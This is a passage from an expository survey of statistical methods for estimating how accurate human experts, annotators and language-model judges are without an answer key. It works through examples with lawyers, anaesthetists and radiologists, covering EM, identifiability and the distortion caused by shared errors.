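This is a sensible use of felt confidence, because the expert's real answers eventually outweigh the claim. Strong and colleagues prove a bound on how many answers that takes. Suppose the prior has an average of 0.9 and a strength of 10, but the expert's true accuracy is 0.6. To bring the estimate within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability, the theorem requires 50 answers to overcome the wrong prior and 738 to allow for random variation, so the larger number applies. The bound is conservative because it has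 to hold for any accuracy, but even a much less conservative calculation would require far more sentences than Zhou's case contains.

The tests on medical images used simulated experts, each always right on one category and less reliable on the others. Each expert supplied 15 answers per category for images with known true labels, or 60 to 165 answers in all. The main measure was the team's accuracy, averaged over every possible share of cases that the program might pass to an expert.

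Tests on images of blood cells used experts whose specialities had not appeared in training. When these experts did little better than guess outside their speciality, the method scored 0.83 and an earlier method, L2D-Pop, scored 0.65. When they were right at least 80% of the time outside it, the scores were 0.93 and 0.90. Knowing a new expert's strengths helps less when all the experts are good at everything.

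The method can handle unfamiliar specialities because the deferral program receives only numbers, such as the model's confidence in its top answer and the expert's estimated accuracy on that kind of case, without the category they refer to. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* takes the same approach and reports better results with new experts on ImageNet-16H, the distorted photographs mentioned earlier, using real annotators' answers.

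### Grouping people by their mistakes

Another option is to cluster the people instead of the cases. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) groups annotators who make similar mistakes, such as confusing horses with deer. It takes 20 of each annotator's labels for each true category. If the true categories are unknown, it uses the ones that a separate program estimates are most likely. It then clusters these lists of labels into profiles, estimates one confusion matrix per profile, and trains a separate model to work with each group.

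A newcomer labels a small set of images with known answers, and a classifier uses those labels to match the newcomer to a profile. For CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, this set contains 200 images. The legal equivalent would be about 25 cases as long as Zhou's, with an established label for every sentence.

In one test, the newcomers were 2,022 of the people who labelled CIFAR-10H. They averaged 94.0% accuracy on their own, 99.3% when working with the model for their profile, and 91.1% when the system used one profile for everyone. The gap between the last two figures is not strong evidence for profiles, because the one-profile system was a weak benchmark. The model alone was right on 97.1% of the images, so a one-profile system would have done better by ignoring people's labels completely.

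It is also unclear how distinct the profiles are. Pitawela and colleagues chose the number of profiles with a silhouette score, which is close to 1 for well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. For both CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N, another set of human labels for CIFAR-10 images, the best score was 0.01, with two profiles. But giving CIFAR-10N users a profile other than the predicted one lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 92%, so the models for the two profiles must differ in ways that affect accuracy. As with ProtoEM, adding more groups did not keep improving accuracy, which was 97.2% with ten.

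Two features of the tests probably made the results look better than they would in practice. The system turns away people who did better than the model on the 200 images, because it might make their answers worse, so the 2,022 people include none of them. Pitawela and colleagues also generated the test answers from each person's estimated error rates instead of using the person's actual answers. The artificial mistakes therefore depend only on an image's category, so a person is no more likely to mislabel a blurred horse than a clear one.

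### Learning from a few demonstrations

Systems that adapt to new people usually need a lot of data from other people first. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) try to reduce the amount needed in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*. Each training expert labels a small number of images with known answers, and a neural network learns from these labels to predict whether the expert would be right on other images. If the network predicts that the expert would be right, the program fills in the true label as the expert's answer. Otherwise, it picks a wrong label at random. The program then trains a deferral system on these invented labels. A new expert provides 50 labelled examples, and the system adapts without further training.

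With 100 labels per training expert on CIFAR-10, the expert and classifier together classified about 89% of images correctly, compared with 82% for the experts alone and 76.3% for the classifier alone. Ramgolam and colleagues chose a weak classifier because a strong one would leave the experts little to do. A simpler system that treated all experts alike reached 85.8%, so adapting to each expert accounted for only about 3 of the roughly 13 percentage points gained over the classifier.

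Each of the ten artificial experts was always right on eight of the ten categories and always wrong on the other two. These conditions are nearly ideal for learning from a few examples, because one answer per category reveals almost everything about an expert. Ramgolam and colleagues say that their method needs experts to be consistent on similar cases and that inconsistent answers in the small starting set can do disproportionate harm. The method would suit Ahn, whose wrong rule produces the same mistake every time, much better than Cole, whose standard shifts from month to month. With experts who knew only two of the ten categories, the best version of the method was 0.9 points worse than the classifier alone.

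*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses a small assessment of each expert, rather than a trained deferral system, to decide who should get the cases that are ambiguous to the model. This method matched or outperformed trained systems when data were scarce and needed up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. The paper leaves unassessed experts to future work.

The table compares what these methods need from a newcomer.

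| Method | Answers from the newcomer | Known true answers for them? | Newcomers in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoEM (Huang and colleagues) | None | No | Simulated, with random errors |
| Beta estimate for each category (Strong and colleagues) | 60 to 165 | Yes | Simulated specialists |
| Profiles of annotators (Pitawela and colleagues) | 200 for ten categories | Yes | Answers generated from real people's error rates |
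| Few demonstrations (Ramgolam and colleagues) | 50 | Yes | Simulated, with fixed strengths |

ProtoEM is the only one of the four methods that needs no data from a newcomer, but its estimates therefore reflect nothing specific to that person. The others need someone to establish the right answers to at least several dozen cases. That could be practical for a law firm, which could give every new lawyer the same test file and reuse the answers. However, the results would only measure how lawyers do on the test file, and they may take more care over a test than over ordinary work.

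Other experts' answers can sometimes replace the answer key. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with no information about any expert. It estimates the accuracy of an expert with s apparently correct answers out of t as (s + 1)/(t + 2), which is 0.5 for a newcomer. The program asks at least two experts about each case and adds more until confidence in the combined answer is high enough. It then uses expectation-maximization (EM) on all the answers so far to estimate who was right.

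Bary and colleagues estimate one accuracy per expert instead of a full confusion matrix, because a matrix would need many more answers. In a test on tweets about the weather, with crowd workers in place of experts, the program reached 88% accuracy by asking an average of 6 people per tweet, while asking a fixed number of people required 12 for the same accuracy. The method can't help a lawyer who works alone, because it estimates each person's accuracy only by comparing their answers with other people's.

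## Comparing several judges who saw the same cases

When several people judge the same cases, researchers can use the pattern of their disagreements to estimate how often each person is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes how to do this for medical records, where many entries may be wrong and the true one is unavailable. Kerrigan and colleagues later adapted the method to one person and one model.

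Dawid and Skene's data came from five anaesthetists who rated 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, based on a standard form for each patient. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, and the other four rated each form once, for a total of 315 ratings.

The model assumes that every patient has one true score. Its unknowns are the share of patients with each true score and a confusion matrix for each anaesthetist. With those in hand, Bayes' rule would give the probability that a patient's true score is k, which is proportional to

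(share of patients with score k) × (chance of the first rating if the truth is k) × (chance of the second rating if the truth is k) × …

Multiplying these chances requires conditional independence. EM, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", then alternates as before, but it uses the other anaesthetists' ratings in place of the model probabilities that Kerrigan and colleagues used. If five of a patient's seven ratings are 2, the program might start with a five-sevenths probability that the patient's true rating is 2. An anaesthetist who often contradicts the others gets higher estimated error rates and so has less influence in the next round.

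In *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) refitted the model to the same data. When a patient's true score was 1, the first anaesthetist gave the correct score an estimated 86% of the time and a score of 2 an estimated 10% of the time. Most of the anaesthetists' errors were one point off. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model assigned almost all the probability to a single score, but for the third patient it assigned 61% to a score of 2 and 39% to a score of 1.

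For an anaesthetist who rated each form once, the estimated error rates on patients with a true score of 4 come mostly from the prior. Only about 7% of the patients, or about three people, had that score, so the anaesthetist gave them only about three ratings in total. Pullin and colleagues' prior counts as roughly eight imaginary ratings for each true score, 60% of them correct.

### Counting the unknowns

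EM returns error rates even when the data do not determine them. The rates are identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would single out one set of rates. With yes-or-no answers, a simple count shows when they are not identifiable. Suppose two lawyers mark the same 100 sentences.

| | Second lawyer: key | Second lawyer: not key |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer: key | 34 | 16 |
| First lawyer: not key | 16 | 34 |

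If half the sentences are key, both lawyers may be right 80% of the time. But the first lawyer could also be right every time and the second 68% of the time, or the reverse. All three explanations produce this table, and so do many others. The table's four numbers must add up to 100, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns, which are the share of key sentences and two error rates for each lawyer.

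Researchers often avoid the problem by treating one of the judges as the answer key. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, warn that this exaggerates the other judge's errors. Doing so here would put the second lawyer's accuracy at 68% even if it were actually 80%. They mention a computer program for diagnosis that looked worse than it was because its evaluators assumed a physician's diagnoses were correct.

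A third judge helps because the number of possible answer patterns doubles with each judge, while each judge adds only two unknowns. For R judges there are 2^R − 1 free frequencies and 2R + 1 unknowns.

| Who judges | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 3 |
| Two judges | 3 | 5 |
| Three judges | 7 | 7 |
| Four judges | 15 | 9 |
| Two judges, two groups of cases | 6 | 6 |

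*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) applies the three-judge design to radiologists who read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. The radiologists were looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs (pleural thickening). All three reported it in 34 men, and none reported it in 1,513.

| Estimate | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
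|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men reported as positive | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Affected men missed | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Affected men missed, if the majority is always right | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |

Using the majority as the answer key makes the radiologists look better at finding the disease than they are. When two of the three miss the disease in an affected man, the majority counts him as healthy, so neither miss is recorded and the third radiologist's correct diagnosis counts as a false alarm.

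An estimate can be identifiable but still imprecise. Under the model, only about 91 of the men were affected, and the 95% confidence interval for the first radiologist's miss rate runs from about 2% to 45%. A lawyer's error rate on a rare label, such as a focus of dispute, would be similarly hard to estimate precisely.

### Two judges and two groups

Hui and Walter showed that two judges are enough to estimate error rates if they judge two groups of cases with different shares of positive cases, and if each judge's error rates are the same in both groups. Each group supplies three independent frequencies, so there are six in total. This matches the number of unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the share of positive cases in each group.

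To see why the second group helps, suppose the two lawyers above also mark 100 sentences from another kind of document, of which only 10 are key. If both are right 80% of the time, they both mark "key" on 10 sentences, each marks "key" alone on 16, and neither does on 58. If the first lawyer were always right, the second would have found 34 of 50 key sentences (68%) in the first group and 10 of 26 (38%) in the second. The same error rates cannot produce both figures, so the second group rules out the possibility that the first lawyer is always right.

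Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine. They used results from 555 people in a school district, of whom an estimated 2.7% were infected, and 1,322 people in a study at a sanatorium, where the estimate was 71.7%. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of infected people and the Tine test missed 3.1%. The sanatorium study also reported results for 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, of whom the Mantoux missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%. The differences between these rates and the estimates are well within the margin of error. However, this comparison checks only the estimates of missed infections, not those of false alarms.

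The requirement of equal error rates can be hard to meet. Hui and Walter suggest splitting a population by sex or age, but Walter and Irwig point out that a mammogram's accuracy may change with age because breast tissue does. Likewise, a firm could compare lawyers on theft and forgery cases only if each lawyer were equally accurate on both.

### Swapped labels

Even when the counts match, the data fit equally well if the two true answers are swapped. This is the ambiguity mentioned earlier for methods that rely only on people's labels. With the answers swapped, the two lawyers would be right only 20% of the time.

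Hui and Walter rule out the mirror image by assuming that the established test is better than guessing, meaning its two error rates add up to less than 1. Assuming this about one judge is enough, because it fixes what everyone's answers mean. ELAM has four labels, so the hidden categories can be matched to their names in 24 ways. Pullin and colleagues favour the right match by assuming in their prior that raters are more often right than wrong.

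### One accuracy per judge

The calculation becomes short enough to do by hand if each judge has a single accuracy, the same for both true answers. Two judges with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Let s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The equation then becomes

2A − 1 = s₁ × s₂.

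Suppose three lawyers, Gray, Hart and Ivers, mark the same sentences and agree as follows.

| Pair | Agreement | 2A − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and Hart | 74% | 0.48 |
| Gray and Ivers | 66% | 0.32 |
| Hart and Ivers | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two values that involve Gray and dividing by the third cancels Hart and Ivers:

s² for Gray = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So s is 0.8 and Gray's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Hart and 70% for Ivers. It doesn't require knowing the share of key sentences.

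We can also use these accuracies to weight the votes. Suppose half of all sentences are key, and Gray marks one "key" while Hart and Ivers mark it "not key". Gray's mark gives odds of 9 to 1 for "key". The other two marks give odds of 4 to 1 and 2.33 to 1 for "not key", or 9.33 to 1 together. The sentence therefore has only a 51% chance of not being key, but a majority vote would label it "not key" without recording that uncertainty.

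Small samples can make the estimate unreliable. If the three had marked 100 sentences, Hart and Ivers could easily have agreed on 57 instead of 62 by chance, which would put Gray's estimated accuracy at 102%. The formula divides by how much the other two judges agree beyond what guessing would produce, so it works badly when they are weak and fails when one of them is only guessing.

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same table, so agreement rates alone don't rule out this mirror image either. The ambiguity disappears with three or more options if a judge who errs is equally likely to pick any wrong one. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli et al., 2026) proves that the accuracies are then identifiable even if every judge does worse than chance, as long as at least three of them are not at chance level. With three options, two judges who are each right two-thirds of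 the time agree on half of the cases. Two judges who are never right also agree on half, because they choose between the same two wrong answers. Agreement among three judges distinguishes the two kinds, since three of the first kind all agree 31% of the time and three of the second kind 25%.

### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists studying what communities believe arrived at nearly the same equations. A researcher who wants to know which illnesses a community considers contagious has no answer key, and some informants know the community's beliefs better than others. In 1986, Romney, Weller and Batchelder proposed cultural consensus theory, which estimates the answers and the informants' competence together.

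The theory assumes that an informant with competence D knows the answer to a share D of the questions and guesses evenly among the L options on the rest. Two informants then give the same answer at a rate of

D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L.

With four options, two judges with competences of 0.8 and 0.6 match 61% of the time. The researcher finds the competences that best fit the match rates of every pair. With two options, competence is the same as s above. Gray, who is right 90% of the time, would count as knowing 80% of the answers and guessing the rest, half of them correctly.

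The "correct" answer here is what the community believes. If the community wrongly believes that an illness is contagious, an informant who shares the mistake counts as competent. Applied to lawyers, the method would measure how well each one knows prevailing practice. That may be the most anyone can measure on a question like whether someone took "reasonable" care. The theory also assumes one shared set of answers, so it would not suit a profession divided into two schools of thought.

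### Cases that are harder than others

Dawid and Skene's model gives a judge the same error rates on every case with the same true answer. This can be unfair when judges see different cases, because someone who gets the hard ones looks less able. GLAD, a model that Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, gives each judge an ability a and each case an easiness b, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

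1 / (1 + e^(−ab)).

In GLAD, a judge with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a case with an easiness of 1, but only 62% of the time when the easiness is 0.25. A judge with an ability of 0.5 is also right 62% of the time on the easier case. The two judges would therefore have the same accuracy if the first saw only the harder cases and the second saw only the easier ones. GLAD can still distinguish their abilities if enough other people have judged both kinds of case.

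Easiness in GLAD is always positive, so a capable judge's chance of being correct falls towards 50% on very hard cases but never below it. The model therefore cannot represent the "wicked" cases described earlier, on which most experts are confidently wrong.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, also let cases differ in how sharply they separate good judges from poor ones and how easy they are to guess. They argue that Dawid and Skene's model fails to reproduce the patterns in real rating data, which biases models trained on its results. But more realistic models are harder to justify without an answer key. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, say it is unclear whether models with case difficulty are identifiable.

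A simpler model may work better when ratings are scarce. The full model for five anaesthetists and four scores has 63 unknowns. Assuming that each anaesthetist's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong scores reduces this to 23, but that would be a poor assumption here because the anaesthetists' errors were mostly one point off. Pullin and colleagues also describe a hierarchical version that pulls each judge's error rates towards the group's, as a beta prior does for a newcomer.

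### Judges who share cases only in pairs

In a large group, three particular people may rarely see the same case. Even if they do, estimating how common each combination of their answers is takes a lot of data, because three lawyers using ELAM's labels can produce 64 combinations, compared with 16 for two lawyers.

Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, prove that comparing judges in pairs is enough to estimate each judge's rates if some of the judges are very reliable. Suppose a lawyer marks 80% of key sentences and 10% of the others as "key", and one colleague is always right. The lawyer will then mark 80% of the sentences that the colleague marks "key" and 10% of those that the colleague marks "not key", so comparing the two gives the lawyer's true rates.

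A less reliable colleague confuses some key sentences with ones that aren't key. If only 75% of the sentences this colleague marks "key" are key, the lawyer marks 62.5% of those sentences "key" too. Every such figure lies between the lawyer's true rates of 10% for sentences that aren't key and 80% for those that are, so the program can use the lowest and highest figures as estimates without knowing which colleague is reliable. With more than two labels, a different colleague can be the reliable one for each label. If no colleague is reliable enough, the lowest figure is too high and the highest too low, which makes the lawyer appear less accurate than they are.

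Ibrahim and Fu later weakened the conditions and found a way to fill in the missing figures for pairs of judges who have no cases in common. If each judge has a single accuracy, the method reduces to the earlier arithmetic. Suppose Gray and Hart have never shared a case, but Gray and Jones have, as have Hart and Ivers, and Ivers and Jones. If the values of 2A − 1 for those three pairs are 0.40, 0.24 and 0.20, the value for Gray and Hart must be 0.40 × 0.24 / 0.20 = 0.48, so they would agree 74% of the time. A firm could make this calculation possible by giving a few files to two lawyers instead of one.

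### Experts who never share a case

Most professionals work on separate cases, since few clients will pay for three lawyers to read the same file. Geva and Saar-Tsechansky developed a way to rank such experts without knowing the true answers. *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts’ Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2021) builds on this method to estimate the experts' actual accuracy.

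Their program trains a separate model on each expert's past decisions to predict how that expert would decide the others' cases. It combines these models into an ensemble and uses them to compute a quality score for each expert.

Such a comparison can rank people more easily than it can measure their accuracy. Suppose an ensemble matches one expert's decisions 74% of the time and another's 62%. If the ensemble is right on 80% of cases and its errors are independent of theirs, the formula for pairs puts the experts' accuracies at 90% and 70%. If the ensemble is right on 90%, their accuracies are 80% and 65%. The first expert ranks higher either way, but without true answers we can't tell which pair of figures is right. A manager could use the ranking to decide whom to consult first, but not to decide whether either expert is accurate enough.

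Dong and colleagues therefore use a small number of decisions with established answers. Their program learns how quality scores relate to accuracy and combines the result with a count of each expert's correct decisions. The count gets more weight as more answers become available. They report improvements of up to 88% over the best alternative when established answers were scarce. A variant works when none of the experts decided the cases with established answers.

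The method requires every expert's cases to come from the same mix. If a firm sends its hardest cases to its best lawyer, that lawyer may rank below a colleague who handles routine ones.

### A test with nine language models

Rozza and colleagues tested this kind of estimation in October 2026 on language models, whose answers are easy to check afterwards. Nine small models answered 1,560 questions, most of them multiple-choice. The researchers used EM to estimate one reliability per model from the unlabelled answers to half the questions, then scored the combined answers on the other half.

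| How the program combined the models | One answer per model | Eight answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| Weights estimated by EM, no true answers | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Weights calculated from true answers | 73.0% | 76.2% |

Knowing the true answers brought almost no advantage. EM's small lead in the last column was not significant once Rozza and colleagues allowed for the variation from refitting the weights. However, with one answer per question, the best single model scored 75.0%, more than the whole group did. The group overtook it only when the program had eight answers from each model and used their full spread. Records of human decisions usually resemble the first column.

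A method can weight models well even if it estimates their accuracy badly. Rozza and colleagues ran two other methods that estimate each model's accuracy from its agreement with the others. Both ranked the models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97 between the estimated and true order, but they overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 and 10 percentage points. The models often gave the same wrong answer, which these methods treat as evidence of accuracy. The EM method's confidence in its combined answers was also far too high, averaging 99.1% when only 76.9% of them were right.

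EM's result could depend heavily on its starting values. With one answer per model, starting every model's reliability at 60% led to the 72.3% in the table. Starting at 30% led to a solution that voted against the strongest models and got only 8% to 9% of the questions right. That solution fitted the unlabelled answers better than the useful one did, so choosing by fit would have selected the worse solution. Starting at 60% in effect built in the assumption that the models were right more often than wrong.

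Groups of three were even more fragile. When the method gave a model's eight answers the combined weight of a single answer, 58 of the 84 possible trios collapsed to an average accuracy of 15.8%, and changing the starting values did not help. Giving the eight answers their full weight prevented this in every trio. The proof that three judges are enough assumes independent errors and unlimited data, and these trios had neither.

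## When judges share errors, and how to check an estimate

We can count a lawyer's errors, whatever caused them, if we have an answer key. EM has no key, so it infers accuracy from how often the lawyer agrees with a model or with colleagues. Two lawyers may give a sentence the same mark because both are right or because both learned the same wrong rule. The assumption of conditional independence rules out the second explanation, so EM attributes any agreement beyond chance to both lawyers being right. If the assumption is false, EM counts shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

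### A lawyer who copies the model

In the earlier example, a calibrated model gives 100 of the 200 sentences a 0.9 probability of being key and the other 100 a probability of 0.3. This time the lawyer sees the model's output and always copies the more probable answer.

| Model's probability | Sentences that are key | Lawyer marks "key" | Lawyer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 of 100 | 100 | 10 |
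| 0.3 | 30 of 100 | 0 | 30 |

The lawyer marks 90 of the 120 key sentences "key", a rate of 0.75, and 10 of the 80 others, a rate of 0.125. They are wrong on 20% of all sentences. A program that assumes independence looks for rates a and b that satisfy

0.9a + 0.1b = 1

0.3a + 0.7b = 0.

The solution is a = 1.17 and b = −0.5, which are not probabilities. EM restricts the rates to between 0 and 1, and within those limits the marks are most probable when a = 1 and b = 0. Lowering a or raising b from there makes the marks less probable, and the log-likelihood has only one peak. EM's estimates are therefore a = 1 and b = 0, which would mean the lawyer makes no errors.

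With those rates, the lawyer's mark always overrides the model, so the program treats all 200 answers as certain even though 40 are wrong. Giving it the lawyer's true rates would only partly help. Bayes' rule would then raise a probability of 0.9 to 0.98 and lower one of 0.3 to 0.11, but a copied mark adds no information, so the probabilities should not change.

Complete copying is detectable, because a perfect lawyer would have marked about 90 and 30 sentences, not 100 and 0, but partial copying may not be. Suppose there are 400 sentences in each group. Working alone, the lawyer would mark 70% of the key sentences and 20% of the others, but they copy the model on a random quarter of all sentences. They then mark 295 sentences "key" in the first group and 105 in the second. EM estimates that the lawyer marks about 82% of the key sentences and 3% of the others, which reproduces both totals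 exactly. It therefore estimates the lawyer's error rate at 12%, when the true rate is 24.5%.

Huang and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this problem, because their program switched the simulated lawyers' labels without regard to the model's output.

### Shared training and hard cases

Judges can share errors without seeing each other's answers. Suppose Gray, Hart and Ivers are each right on 80% of sentences. Gray's errors are independent of the others', but Hart and Ivers trained under the same partner and make some of the same mistakes.

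| Pair | Agreement | 2A − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and Hart | 68% | 0.36 |
| Gray and Ivers | 68% | 0.36 |
| Hart and Ivers | 84% | 0.68 |

The formula from the last section gives s² = 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.68 = 0.19 for Gray, an accuracy of 72%. It gives Hart and Ivers 91% each, so Hart and Ivers, who share mistakes, look like the best lawyers in the office.

Hard cases can also inflate the estimate. Suppose three lawyers are each right on 95% of clear sentences and 55% of obscure ones, and half of the sentences are obscure. Their true accuracy is 75%. Each pair agrees on 70.5% of sentences, for which the formula gives an accuracy of 82%. The lawyers' errors are independent within each kind of sentence, but across the whole file they tend to be wrong on the same sentences.

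*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) describes similar causes of shared errors in medical tests. Every test detects a severe infection more easily than a mild one. Tests that work by the same mechanism tend to fail on the same people, and in someone without the disease, a different parasite may cause false positives on several tests at once.

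### How often the problem goes unnoticed

Medical statisticians have used simulations to measure how much shared errors distort estimates, because in a simulation they know who has the disease. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests that were independent except that tests 1 and 2 tended to err together on people with the disease. They varied the tests' accuracy, the share of people with the disease, the strength of the dependence and the number of people, which gave 504 settings with 1,000 datasets each. They then fitted a model that wrongly assumed independence.

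The model typically overestimated the share of diseased people that tests 1 and 2 detect by about 9 percentage points, and by 40 points or more in the worst datasets. Its 95% intervals for these two rates contained the true value only about 18% of the time. That figure fell to about 5% with the largest sample, 5,000 people, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

Okkaoglu and colleagues also tested the standard checks for this problem. One compares the correlation between each pair of tests to the correlation the fitted model predicts. Others compare the number of people who had each combination of results to the number the model predicts. Depending on which was used, the checks missed the problem in 26% to 36% of the datasets. With only 500 people, they missed it in 42% to 58%.

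The first check also tended to point to the wrong tests. It flagged tests 3 and 4, which did not share errors, in 64.9% of the datasets, and tests 1 and 2, which did, in 12.1%. A setting in which every test was 90% accurate shows why. Tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of people, and every other pair agreed on 82%. The model came close to the 87% by treating tests 1 and 2 as more accurate than they were. This made tests 3 and 4 look less accurate, so the model predicted that they would agree on only 79% of people, and the check flagged them because they agreed on 82%. The same effect makes Gray look like the problem in the example above.

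The check worked best when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, but in those settings the estimates had little or no bias to detect.

Keddie and colleagues simulated four blood tests and a laboratory culture test whose errors were independent of theirs. When the blood tests shared errors on infected people and the model ignored this, the culture test's estimates were affected most. The 95% intervals for how often it correctly cleared an uninfected person contained the true value in only 8% of the simulations. Treating the culture test as an answer key was worse, because the intervals for how often the blood tests cleared uninfected people then never contained the true value. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore do less harm than treating an imperfect test as an answer key.

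Keddie and colleagues also reanalysed results from 320 patients in Thailand who might have had melioidosis, a bacterial infection. In a model where the tests' errors were independent, one blood test correctly cleared an estimated 76% of uninfected patients. In a second model, which allowed the blood tests to share errors on both infected and uninfected patients, the estimate fell to 65%. The second model predicted the data better, but without an answer key nobody can confirm that its estimate is closer to the truth.

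### Nine judges worth two votes

Language models make shared errors easier to measure, because a researcher can give many models the same questions with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used the majority label as the correct answer.

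Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. When r is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and when r is 1, they are worth one. The average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would not have helped much, because the figure can never exceed 1/r, here about 2.6.

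The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority on this task (70.7%) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%).

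Shared difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, accounted for only about 7% of the shortfall on the main task. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since the errors of those models had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same company. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, the average correlation rose to 0.46.

Other panels of language models gave similar figures. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes, and in *RoPoLL* (2026), the correlations among 13 judges implied a limit of 1.4 to 2 votes, depending on the dataset. A panel with a low figure can still be useful, since the one in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its members.

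Panels of people may do better. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but drew the ten labels at random from the distribution of all 100 people's answers, without tracking who gave which. The estimate can therefore account for sentences that mislead many people, but not for habits that two particular people, such as Hart and Ivers, share.

The formula also requires knowing which answers were wrong. A firm cannot calculate how many votes its lawyers are worth from unlabelled marks.

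### Models that allow for dependence

If a program accounts for which judges share errors, it can give their agreement less weight. Suppose half of all sentences are key. Gray is right 90% of the time, Hart is right 80% of the time, and Ivers always copies Hart. Gray marks a sentence "key", and the other two mark it "not key". A program that has the correct accuracy for each judge but assumes they err independently gives Hart and Ivers combined odds of 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, against Gray's 9 to 1, and labels the sentence "not key" with 64% confidence. But Ivers's mark adds no information to Hart's, so the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of "key", a probability of 69%.

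Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give a similar example with three judges. Their models add a number for each pair of judges that describes how strongly the two tend to vote together. If these numbers are the same whichever of the two answers is true, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the weights account for judges voting together. If the numbers depend on the true answer, the pattern of agreement between judges is also evidence about which answer is true.

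Balasubramanian and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which every judge says "yes" half of the time whatever the truth is, so no single vote is informative. But the judges tend to agree with one another when the true answer is yes, and much less when it is no. A lopsided vote in either direction therefore suggests that the answer is yes. With enough judges, a program that uses this pattern is almost never wrong, while one that assumes independence gets no information from the votes. The researchers also report better results than standard methods on three real datasets.

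The extra numbers are hard to estimate without an answer key. Four judges provide 15 frequencies for 9 unknowns, but letting every pair share errors, separately for each true answer, adds 12 unknowns, for a total of 21. Researchers therefore usually have to decide in advance which pairs can share errors.

Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. Models with the right pairs were generally much less biased than models that assumed independence, but some bias remained. In simulations based on childhood tuberculosis, these models still overestimated two tests' detection rates by 9 to 13 points on average when the simulated dependence had a different mathematical form from the model's.

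They also tried including a term for every pair of tests, with priors that pull unneeded terms towards zero. This worked reasonably well when the tests shared errors only on people with the disease. When the tests also shared errors on healthy people, only 78% of the runs converged on an answer, and with the largest samples, between 43% and 59% did.

Dependence also matters when a program decides whether to ask for another opinion. Suppose an annotator prefers the longer of two chatbot replies, and a program asks five reviewers in turn whether the label is right. If it counts each approval as odds of 4 to 1, five approvals give odds of 1,024 to 1. But if the reviewers also favour long replies, they may approve the label whether or not it is right, and their approvals are then no evidence that it is. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a program that assumes independence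 can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label in this way.

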